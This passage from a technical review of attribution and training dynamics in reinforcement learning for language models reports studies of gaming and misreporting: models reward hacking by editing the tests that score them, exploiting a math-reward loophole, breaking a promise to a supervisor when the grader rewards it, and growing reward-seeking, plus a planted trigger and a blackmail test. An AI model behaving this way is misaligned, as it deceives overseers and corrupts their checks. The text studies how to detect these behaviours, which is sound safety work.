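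Deng and colleagues tested the score by removing the penalty from the high-scoring tokens and, for comparison, from the same number of random tokens. Removing it from the high-scoring tokens consistently made the correct responses more likely than under standard GRPO, while removing it from random tokens helped only a little. Of the token scores discussed here, this one has the clearest support from an intervention, although the test again covers a single update.

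The benefit to accuracy is less certain. A 1.5-billion-parameter math model averaged 41.1 percent on five benchmarks with GRPO and 41.9 percent with reduced penalties on the high-scoring tokens. Most of that difference comes from solving one more problem on a 30-problem test. Removing every penalty lowered the average to 39.8 percent, so making known correct responses more likely doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate.

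Penalties can also destabilize training, and the cause may not be the tokens where the problem first appears. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines penalized responses containing a token that has become very unlikely under the current policy. Masking different parts of these responses showed that the tokens after the unlikely one caused most of the instability. These later tokens follow a passage that the policy would now rarely produce, but their own ratios are not small, so they still contribute to the gradient.

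### Advantages for tokens and proof steps

Several methods from 2026 try to reward the right tokens by giving tokens within a response different advantages or weights. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to find the faulty step in a formal proof by checking each tactic, a command that carries out one step. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the faulty tactic and all later ones get another. The method subtracts the group's average success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual advantage at the tactic's first token.

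With 64 attempts per problem, this training raised one model's success rate from 56.7 to 59.2 percent on the MiniF2F benchmark but left it at about 19 percent on ProofNet. Those figures compare the model before and after training, so they include the effect of the ordinary reward for a complete proof. Kim and Yun report that adding the tactic scores to that reward worked better than using the reward alone in most settings.

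Without a step checker, a method needs some other sign that a token mattered:

- Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, show the model one of its own correct solutions and measure how much its prediction changes at each token of another response. Tokens where the prediction barely changes get almost no weight. Average results on five benchmarks were 8.1 percent better than with GRPO.
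- *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how much a reward model's score would fall if a meaningless padding token replaced each token in turn.
- *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) uses its own measure of counterfactual sensitivity and gives the more sensitive tokens *smaller* weights.

These methods set how strongly to reinforce each token, but they don't measure its influence. Better benchmark results show only that this weighting helped training. A token can get a large advantage and still barely change the model because its probability was already 0.99. To compute influence after training with these methods, one would replace the shared $\hat A$ in the sum above with each token's own advantage.

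### Finding the tokens behind a behavior

To choose a target function, an investigator can first find the tokens where the trained model behaves differently. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) does this by swapping token choices between a model and its trained version during generation. Swapping a small fraction of the choices was enough to give the original model the benefits of training, or to remove them from the trained one. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) needed the fewest swaps when it picked tokens by how much training had changed their log-probability. These experiments identify which token choices changed, but not which training tokens caused the changes.

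In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) looked for the training signals behind a planted behavior. Nautiyal first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model ten examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT", then used GRPO with a bonus reward to reinforce the link. Whole-response gradients didn't reliably separate responses containing "QZXBT" from others in their group, and the results changed between training runs and even between batches generated by the same model.

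The gradient of the reply token alone gave a more consistent signal. In three runs, its cosine similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with a target built from places where the model had written the token. A signal of this size can be lost when gradients are summed over a long response. If 100 tokens have equally large gradients in unrelated directions, their sum is about ten times as long as any one of them, and a similarity of 0.23 shrinks to about 0.02.

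The result is weaker than it looks because the target was the gradient of the same token, which makes some similarity almost guaranteed. Context still mattered a great deal. When the target placed the token at the start of the reply, the similarity was close to zero in two runs and −0.11 in the third. Nautiyal calls the finding a lead, not a validated method. The gradients came from newly generated responses instead of the original training data. The retraining experiments removed whole responses, so they can't show whether dropping only the reply token's gradient would have prevented the behavior.

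## Dating a change in behavior from saved checkpoints

An investigator can test a model's checkpoints in sequence to find when a trait appeared, rather than which episode caused it. Checkpoints are copies of the model's parameters, and training systems usually save them. This method requires neither gradients nor a judgment about what would have happened without a particular episode. It also works for behavior that is hard to express as a differentiable target function, such as whether a model deceives a supervisor during a long task. Because the checkpoints come from the actual training run, the results include the effects of early data on later data.

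Knowing when a behavior changed can also be more useful than identifying a single episode. If a scoring program has an obvious flaw, hundreds of responses will exploit it, and removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The engineer still needs to know which checkpoint to go back to and whether the exploit began to spread when someone changed the prompts or the scoring program.

### From a rising curve to a pile of episodes

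The investigator gives every checkpoint the same test prompts, samples responses, and records how often the trait appears. They then find the interval where the rate rises and read the episodes the model trained on during it.

If the trait rises once and stays, a binary search takes fewer tests than checking every checkpoint. A run of 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every 50 steps has 20 intervals, and about five tests are enough to find the one where the trait rose. The search can miss a trait that comes and goes.

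The size of the test limits how precisely the change can be dated. Suppose the trait appears in 6 of 300 responses at one checkpoint and 12 of 300 at the next. A difference that large would arise roughly one time in six even if the true rate had not changed.

Finding the two checkpoints between which the behavior changed still leaves many episodes to read. With 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, an interval of 50 steps contains 50 × 64 × 8 = 25,600 candidate episodes. Reading them at one minute each would take about 427 hours. Saving a checkpoint every 5 steps would cut the number to 2,560, and local influence scores could help rank them.

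### When a trait becomes visible and when it becomes likely

A behavior may begin to spread long before the interval where its rate rises fastest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple model of this process, inspired by population genetics. Under GRPO, a behavior gains weight in each batch in proportion to its prevalence $\pi$ (the fraction of responses that show it) and its average advantage.

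Suppose the behavior's rewards are $g$ standard deviations above those of the alternatives. The average reward includes the behavior's own contribution, so its average advantage is $(1-\pi)g$. The change in its log-odds per batch is then

$$\Delta L = c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training setup. A rare behavior spreads slowly because few responses reinforce it. If $cg = 1$ and stays there, an exploit that starts in 0.1 percent of responses spreads as follows:

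| Share of responses with the exploit | Batches needed |
|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| From 1% to 10% | 95 |
| From 10% to 90% | 27 |

A test of 300 responses would usually find no exploits at the start and about three when the exploit rate reached 1 percent. By then, with 512 responses per batch, the model would have trained on about 1,200 exploiting responses. An investigator who read only the last 27 batches would miss all of them.

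If the exploit starts at 0.2 percent in this model, it reaches 1 percent after 403 batches instead of 905. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how the starting model affects such rich-get-richer dynamics.

The Beam researchers compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 post-training runs. They found that a behavior's prevalence before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward together predicted changes in that behavior better than prevalence alone. An investigator could therefore look for rare behaviors with high rewards before they become common.

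### Restarting from a checkpoint

To estimate when the trait became likely to develop, the investigator can restart training from several checkpoints with new random seeds and count how many of the new runs develop it. Suppose it develops in 4 of 20 restarts from step 250 and 17 of 20 from step 300, but the original run doesn't show it until step 450. The episodes to examine are then those between steps 250 and 300, although testing the original run's checkpoints alone would point to a much later window.

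The two-round bandit works the same way. Suppose the trait counts as developed if the final $p$ is above 0.7, which requires drawing action A twice. The chance of two A's is 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.31 before training and 0.62 after a draw of A in round 1. If the investigator deletes that first episode and restarts, the chance falls to zero, because a single A in round 2 raises $p$ only to 0.622. This comparison is resampled retraining with a yes-or-no target, averaged over random numbers.

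Changing the data gives a more direct test of what caused the trait. For example, the investigator could restart from step 250, leave out every exploiting response until step 300, and then train normally. As a control, a second set of restarts would leave out the same number of randomly chosen responses. If only the first set prevents the trait, the exploiting responses in that window probably helped to cause it. Hu and colleagues used a short version of this design when they removed records and repeated a single round.

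Every restart should restore the optimizer's state and any value network as well as the policy. Otherwise the interruption itself could affect later training.

Restarts take a lot of compute. Running 20 restarts from each of steps 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800 of a 1,000-step run takes as much training as 60 complete runs. The estimates are also rough. If 14 of 20 restarts develop the trait, the estimated chance is 70 percent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

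Repeated runs are necessary because a trait that appears in one run may not appear in another. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model was asked to choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong worded this request one way in 30 runs and another way in the other 30. Before this training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained versions claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

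Zhong calls this a toy project, and runs may diverge more when a model rewards itself than they would under a fixed scoring rule. The checkpoint tests every 50 steps can show when a persona appeared in a particular run. Finding out when that persona became likely would require restarting training from those checkpoints, but all 60 runs started from the beginning.

### Three phases in a driving agent

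Hu and colleagues trained the simulated car for 100 rounds of 2,048 records each and tracked the probability that it would slow down when close behind another vehicle. In each round, they examined the records that most increased this probability.

As mentioned earlier, the top records in the first phase reinforced slowing down regardless of traffic, and those in the second came from situations similar to the target one. In a third phase, near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and noise dominated them. The situations in the top records no longer followed a clear pattern.

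To measure the change, Hu and colleagues calculated how much the scores of similar records differed. They called this roughness:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{(a,b)} s_{ab}\,(x_a-x_b)^2}{\sum_{(a,b)} s_{ab}}$$

The sums run over pairs of records $a$ and $b$. Here $x_a$ is record $a$'s influence score divided by the largest score in the round, and $s_{ab}$ is larger when the trained network represents the two records as more similar. Roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second, and stayed low with small fluctuations in the third. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-part arm.

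Because the measure divides by the largest score, a round with one huge score and many tiny ones would have low roughness even if similar records had unrelated scores. Comparing the measured roughness with the roughness after shuffling the scores among the records would show how much of the fall in roughness came from clustering.

The phases affect what an investigator can expect to find in a window. The top records from the first phase would show which actions training rewarded, but not why the car later slowed down in one kind of traffic.

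### Testing for a hidden motive in o3

Some traits don't show up in ordinary tests. A model may write honest answers because its developers want honesty or because it expects the grader, the program that scores its outputs, to reward honesty. The answers look the same as long as the developers and the grader agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second disposition reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they looked for it in four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

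Fine-tuning on invented documents changed what copies of each checkpoint believed. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the alternative, while another learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behavior measures how strongly the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. Because these preferences conflict in each copy's documents, a model that follows the grader can't simply be assuming that users want the same thing.

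The full design used three choices of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. With two copies of each combination, this required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairings that included it. Preferences in the other pairings changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing the documents. The growth in preference for the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

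In a further experiment, the documents set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could then finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
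| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise at about the 87 percent rate given in the table, and the early checkpoint broke its promise well over 40 percent of the time. An ordinary test would have shown frequent promise-breaking at both stages, but not how much more the late model's behavior depended on the grader.

The result places the change only between an early and a late stage of a single run, and it doesn't identify the episodes responsible. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence from other models that reward hacking increases reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks where the models learned to edit the tests that scored them. On one choice of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the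 reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. A third version of each model, trained for as long on tasks where it couldn't edit the tests, would show whether reward hacking or reinforcement learning in general caused the increase.

Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement during training as an early warning, though they say this use still needs validation. A sudden rise might mean the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend.

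### Why a trait spreads

Knowing when reward-seeking grew doesn't explain why it grew. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues address this question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it across different reinforcement learning pipelines.

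The variety of training tasks may be one pressure toward reward-seeking. Suppose training draws equally on 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in about 1 percent of episodes, while working out what the grader checks could help in all of them. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. When starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where this reasoning dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

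If this explanation is right, the pressure toward reward-seeking exists throughout the run. The episodes in the window where reward-seeking becomes visible may be the same kind as earlier ones, and the developers would need to change the reward or the mix of tasks.

### Turns in the update direction

Monitoring the parameters might reveal a change without a test for any particular trait. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven training algorithms. For each weight matrix, it analyzed the total change since the start of training, $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$. The strongest single direction in that change accounted for over 99 percent of the performance gains. That direction also evolved almost linearly, so early checkpoints could be used to predict later ones.

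A sharp change in direction might therefore indicate a problem such as reward hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 24,000 math problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. They compared the strongest direction in $\Delta W_{20}$ with the one in $\Delta W_{80}$. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 for most types of weight matrix when there was no reward hacking. It was about 0.2 lower when the model hacked the reward, and below 0.1 in some layers.

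Comparing two checkpoints can't show when the direction changed or whether it changed suddenly. The reward from the loophole had nearly reached its maximum by about step 50, so the comparison spans the whole rise.

Using the total change since the start also makes late turns hard to detect. If parameters move the same distance at every step and make a single right-angle turn at step 20, the similarity between the total changes at steps 20 and 80 is 0.32. If they turn at step 50 instead, it is 0.86, higher than in the run without reward hacking. Comparing the changes over successive short intervals, such as steps 20 to 30 and 30 to 40, would be a better way to date a turn.

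Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent the change in behavior. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, found the strongest directions of change, and confined later updates to those directions. On a test without the loophole, the model scored 0.51 to 0.53 after two passes through the data, compared with zero for ordinary training. This is better evidence than the similarity scores that the direction of the updates matters. But confining the updates also limits how much the model can learn overall, which could account for some of the benefit. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would show how much.

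### Shared windows and gradual change

When two traits rise in the same window, one may cause the other, or something else may cause both. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training on reward hacking can increase misaligned behavior on unrelated prompts. They also cite it for a partial remedy, inoculation prompting, which reduces the mismatch between what training rewards and what the developers seem to want. Such a remedy can help separate the two traits, because if the model still hacks but its other misaligned behavior decreases, hacking alone can't explain that behavior.

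Investigators who correctly date a change in behavior can still remove the wrong data. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For both traits, dropping certain small sets of prompts from training left the trait in place, but having a different model write the responses to those prompts removed it. The cause was mostly an unexpected transfer of behavior from the model that originally wrote the responses. The data in this study was fixed. In on-policy training, the model writes its own responses, so filtering them could run into a similar problem.

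Some traits also have no single date of emergence. Suppose every training step raises a trait's log-odds by 0.1, starting from −6, where the trait appears in 0.25 percent of responses. The rate reaches 10 percent at step 38, 50 percent at step 60 and 90 percent at step 82. A graph of the rate would seem to show the trait emerging in the middle of the run, and its date would depend on the chosen threshold, although every step raised the log-odds equally. A graph of the log-odds would be a straight line, giving the investigator no reason to single out the episodes from steps 38 to 82.

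## Do the estimates match what retraining shows?

The direct way to check an influence estimate is to remove the item, retrain, and compare the measured and predicted changes in the target function. Researchers have rarely done this for on-policy training. Hiraoka and colleagues tested PIToD on self-influence instead, and Zhu and colleagues judged CROPI by the accuracy of models trained on the data it selected. The main comparisons with retraining across rounds test RL-IF and the method of an earlier workshop paper.

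Whether the estimates match retraining depends on whether the retraining uses fixed-rollout replay or resampling, because an episode's true effect differs between the two. Even for fixed datasets, Rege notes, Bae and colleagues showed that practical influence calculations often approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining. Finding out how the policy would have turned out without an episode requires resampling, but resampling adds so much random variation that a single episode's effect is very hard to measure.

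### How many retrainings one episode takes

Let $X$ be the final return of a normal run and $Y$ the final return of a run without the episode. Suppose each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across random seeds, and the two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Averaging over $N$ pairs of runs divides this variance by $N$, so the standard error of the average difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/N}$. For an effect of size $\delta$ to equal two standard errors, the number of pairs must be

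$$N = \frac{8\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose the final return has a standard deviation of 100 between runs, and one episode changes it by 0.1. With independent runs, $N$ is 8 × 10,000 / 0.01, or 8 million pairs. If both runs in a pair use the same random numbers, their returns tend to rise and fall together, and the number drops:

| Correlation within a pair | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000,000 |
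| 0.9 | 800,000 |
| 0.99 | 80,000 |
| 0.9999 | 800 |

Even an experiment of this size would fail to detect the effect about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above.

In the two-round bandit, using the same random number in round 2 gives the two final values of $p$ a correlation of 0.78, which cuts the number of pairs needed by about 72 percent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) shared random numbers between language models when comparing them on benchmarks, which reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent.

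Removing more data at once greatly reduces the number of independent pairs needed, $N$, because $N$ is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If 1,000 episodes each add 0.1 to the return and their effects add up, removing all of them lowers the return by 100, and eight pairs are enough. Tests of attribution methods therefore often remove large subsets, although these tests give less information about any single episode.

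### Sharing random numbers

In a simulator, random numbers determine the starting state, chance events in the environment, the policy's actions and the order of the minibatches. Two runs with the same seed can still get different random numbers at the same step, because a generator produces one long sequence. If the changed policy's first episode ends ten steps early, its second episode starts at an earlier point in the sequence, and every later draw is misaligned with the original run. To keep the draws aligned, the program can use the round, episode and step numbers to compute a separate seed for each draw.

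A policy for a simulated robot usually outputs an average value for each joint's movement, then adds random noise to it. If both runs add the same noise, a small change to the policy changes the movement slightly.

Choosing among separate actions or tokens is harder. The bandit's rule, which picks A when $u < p$, extends to several options by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per option, but the result then depends on the order of the segments. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes:

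| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Changed probability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the original draw gave outcome 2, so $u$ was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the segments in numerical order, the same $u$ now gives outcome 3, although outcome 2 is as likely as before and outcome 3 is less likely. If the segment for outcome 4 comes before the segment for outcome 3, the same $u$ gives outcome 4 instead.

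The *Gumbel-max* method doesn't depend on the order. For each token $v$, the program draws a number $u_v$ between 0 and 1, converts it to noise $g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$, and picks the token with the largest value of

$$\log p_v + g_v$$

This selects each token with exactly its probability $p_v$. The retraining run then reuses the same noise with its own probabilities. Suppose token A has probability 0.60 and noise 0.2, and token B has probability 0.40 and noise 0.5. A is selected because its log probability plus noise is −0.31, compared with −0.42 for B. If the removal lowers A's probability to 0.58, A is still selected, but at 0.55 B is selected instead.

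Oberst and Sontag prove that the choice can switch from one option to another only if the second option's probability has grown by a larger factor than the first's. In the four-outcome example, outcome 2 can therefore stay or switch to outcome 4, but not to outcome 3.

They also stress that data can't establish which sampling method is the true one, because all the methods produce the same probabilities. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where nobody knows how chance enters a patient's recovery. In a training run, the sampler is software, so the investigator can look up how it works or choose it in advance. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, PyTorch uses Gumbel-max sampling by default.

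Storing the noise for every vocabulary token at every position would take a lot of space. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) instead save the random number generator's state at each position, which takes 16 integers in PyTorch, and regenerate the noise from it. The guarantee about switching can fail under sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens, but the researchers found that reusing the noise still kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

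### How runs drift apart

Shared noise keeps two runs aligned only while their policies choose the same tokens. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between two policies' next-token probabilities, or half the sum of the absolute differences. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) prove in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise picks the same token for both policies with probability at least $(1-D)/(1+D)$. No sampling method can make the tokens match with probability above $1-D$.

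These limits are close to 1 for a single token, but a response contains many. If $D$ is 0.001 at every position, a response of 500 tokens stays identical with a probability between 37 and 61 percent. If $D$ is 0.01, the probability is below 1 percent. Even when $D$ is only 0.00001, the probability that all 512 such responses in a batch stay identical is at most 8 percent.

Even with the same noise, two texts may differ greatly after their first different token. Chatzi and colleagues had a language model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the original noise. The new story matched the original for a while, but the endings differed. Lyra ends up alone after losing everything for riches, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love. When the rest was regenerated with fresh noise, the story diverged after only a few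 tokens.

Control tasks have the same problem. Oberst and Sontag compared recorded treatments of simulated sepsis patients with the treatments another policy would have chosen. For one patient, all five alternative histories matched the recorded one exactly until the treatments differed.

During training, a changed response may get a different reward, so the next update moves the two policies further apart and more responses differ in the following round. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore much more plausible after two rounds than after a hundred. If the correlation falls to zero, sharing random numbers no longer reduces the number of runs needed, but it doesn't bias the estimate of the average effect.

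### Exactly reproducible training

Two runs can also differ when no data has been removed. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names the varying order of these additions as the typical source of nondeterminism in training. The resulting error is tiny, but it can change which of two tokens is chosen when their scores are almost tied.

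The order can also depend on how many requests the processor handles at once, known as the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that changes in batch size were the main reason a language model gave different answers to the same prompt even without random sampling. A removal in a leave-one-out test can change batch sizes. If one response ends earlier than in the original run, the responses generated alongside it continue in a smaller batch, and rounding alone may change them.

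Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* versions of the main calculations, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. An 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5 percent. The company and the developers of the training software slime also made reinforcement learning runs fully reproducible.

Later work has reduced the overhead and covered more hardware setups. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) uses a fixed order of additions when several processors share a calculation, so the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute identical probabilities. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) also aims for identical results across different ways of dividing the work. With *Detent* (2026), models with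 up to 70 billion parameters can regenerate their training responses bit for bit, even in different batches. A trainer using the same calculations matches every token's log-probability, and generation takes about 3 percent longer.

An investigator can check such a setup by repeating the original run with nothing removed. The final parameters should be identical, and any difference roughly shows how much noise the hardware adds to a measured effect.

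If training is exactly reproducible, one retraining measures an episode's effect in a particular run with no statistical error. The original and retrained runs can still drift apart, so measuring the average effect requires many pairs of runs.

### The LDS on Ant and HalfCheetah

RL-IF estimates an average effect. Liu and colleagues explain that removing a single record usually has a negligible effect on the final policy, while chance events in the environment make retrainings vary widely. They therefore used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests many records at once. With $s(z)$ for the score of record $z$ and $\Delta_i$ for the average measured effect of removing subset $S_i$,

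$$\mathrm{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } \sum_{z\in S_i} s(z) \text{ and } \Delta_i$$

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and a random ranking scores about 0 on average. Because only ranks count, a method can reach 1 even if all its predicted effects are ten times too large.

The test covered two consecutive rounds of PPO with a KL penalty on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each, letting the updated policy generate new later episodes. They repeated this with three random seeds, which makes 9,600 retrainings per task. The table gives the LDS with its standard error:

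| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF, optimization only | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| RL-IF, full | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF's scores clearly contain some information about what retraining would show, but not much. If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of about 0.2 means RL-IF would order two random subsets correctly 56 or 57 percent of the time. The figure for TracIn would be 52 percent on Ant and 55 percent on HalfCheetah. RL-IF's lead over TracIn is uncertain, since on each task it is less than twice the standard error these figures imply for the difference, but RL-IF did better on both tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

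Each subset was probably a large share of the data. In the main experiments on these tasks, eight copies of the simulator each ran for 512 steps per round, which gives 4,096 records. If the test used the same settings, each subset was as large as a whole round, so the subsets must have been drawn from both rounds, and each contained half of the 8,192 records.

Removing half the data is a severe test of a method that extrapolates from tiny changes in the weights of training records. Even on fixed datasets, MAGIC's accuracy fell as the removed subsets grew from 1 to 20 percent of the data. If the subsets included records from both rounds, it is also unclear what removing them would mean, because the changed policy generates a new second round that replaces the original records. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they handled this.

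### How high the score could have gone

Noise in the retrainings also limits the LDS, because even perfect scores can't predict luck. Suppose the true effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and single retrainings without the same subset vary with a standard deviation of $s$. With $n$ retrainings per subset, the highest correlation that perfect scores could be expected to reach is about

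$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2/n}}$$

With 32 retrainings, this *noise ceiling* is 0.98 if $\tau$ equals $s$, and RL-IF's 0.19 on Ant would be a poor result. If $\tau$ is a tenth of $s$, the ceiling is 0.49, and 0.19 would be almost 40 percent of that. Liu and colleagues don't report a ceiling, so readers can't separate errors in the estimates from noise in the measurements.

They could estimate the ceiling from the existing runs by splitting each subset's 32 retrainings into two groups of 16, averaging each group, and correlating the two sets of averages across the 100 subsets. If that correlation were $r$, the ceiling for all 32 would be about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$. For example, a correlation of 0.3 would give a ceiling of 0.68.

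The 32 retrainings for each subset used independent random numbers, so some subsets got luckier draws than others. Reusing the same 32 sets of random numbers for every subset would have made the comparison fairer without more compute. Over two rounds, the runs might have stayed similar enough for this to help a lot, although removing half the data would have made them diverge faster than removing one episode.

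The LDS is also weak evidence of whether a method can find the few records that matter most. The total for a random half of the data includes thousands of small scores, and errors in these can hide a correct ranking of the extreme ones. Testing the extremes would require deleting individual records or small groups with very high or low scores. This is easier on a small task such as FrozenLake, where Liu and colleagues tested deletions and got much higher correlations.

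### Agreement with fixed-rollout replay

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier workshop paper, reports a strong correlation between its estimates and leave-one-out retraining done by fixed-rollout replay. Its authors are four of the six researchers who later developed RL-IF. Liu and colleagues also compared RL-IF with replay and found high correlations that declined slowly over longer horizons.

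Replay is an easier test, partly because it has far less noise. The changed policy never acts, so its actions and the environment add no randomness. If the minibatches also stay in the same order and the hardware is deterministic, one retraining gives the exact effect of removing a single record without averaging over seeds, and the noise ceiling is 1.

SGD-influence and the optimization-only version of RL-IF both calculate the slope of the replay effect, so comparing them with replay shows whether that slope extrapolates well to a full removal. The comparison would also reveal a programming error or a bad approximation of the curvature. It can't show whether it is acceptable to ignore how a removal changes later data, because replay keeps that data fixed too. For example, resampling switches the second draw from A to B in about one bandit run in eight. In those runs, an estimate that agrees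 closely with replay badly underestimates the first episode's effect.

Replay is more informative when learning rates are small, because Rege's result then implies that replay and resampling have similar average effects. Running both tests on the same subsets could show where RL-IF's errors come from. Low agreement with replay would suggest that they come from the linear extrapolation. If agreement with replay is high but the LDS under resampling is well below the noise ceiling, that would suggest that the scores misestimate the effect of changes in later data.

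## Does an episode's effect on later data matter?

Liu and colleagues conclude that attribution can often ignore how an episode changes later data. Hu and colleagues had warned that ignoring this effect could cause errors that grow exponentially over rounds. Both can be right, because the error depends on whether later training shrinks or enlarges small differences, and on how much of the remaining difference came from changes in the data.

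### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, it uses outcomes that the old model affected.

They write the data distribution as a function of the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. In repeated retraining, each new model minimizes the loss on the data that the previous model produced:

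$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z,\theta)\big]$$

A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it produces.

Suppose the bank predicts a single default rate for all its customers. The true rate is 5 percent plus half of the predicted rate, because a higher prediction means higher interest, which causes more defaults. If the bank starts by predicting 5 percent and keeps retraining, its predictions rise to 7.5, 8.75 and 9.4 percent, and approach a stable point at 10 percent.

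Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the parameters. The smoothness $\beta$ is how quickly the loss gradient can change as the parameters or the data change. The third quantity, $m$, is the smallest curvature of the loss. If two models differ by some distance, their retrained versions differ by at most

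$$q = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{m}$$

times that distance. When $q$ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable point. For the bank, with half the squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $m$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so each round halves any difference.

### How long a deletion lasts

Suppose the bank deletes some records in one round, which raises that round's prediction by 1 percentage point. The next prediction is then 0.5 points higher than it would have been, and the one after that 0.25 points higher. After five rounds, about 3 percent of the original difference remains.

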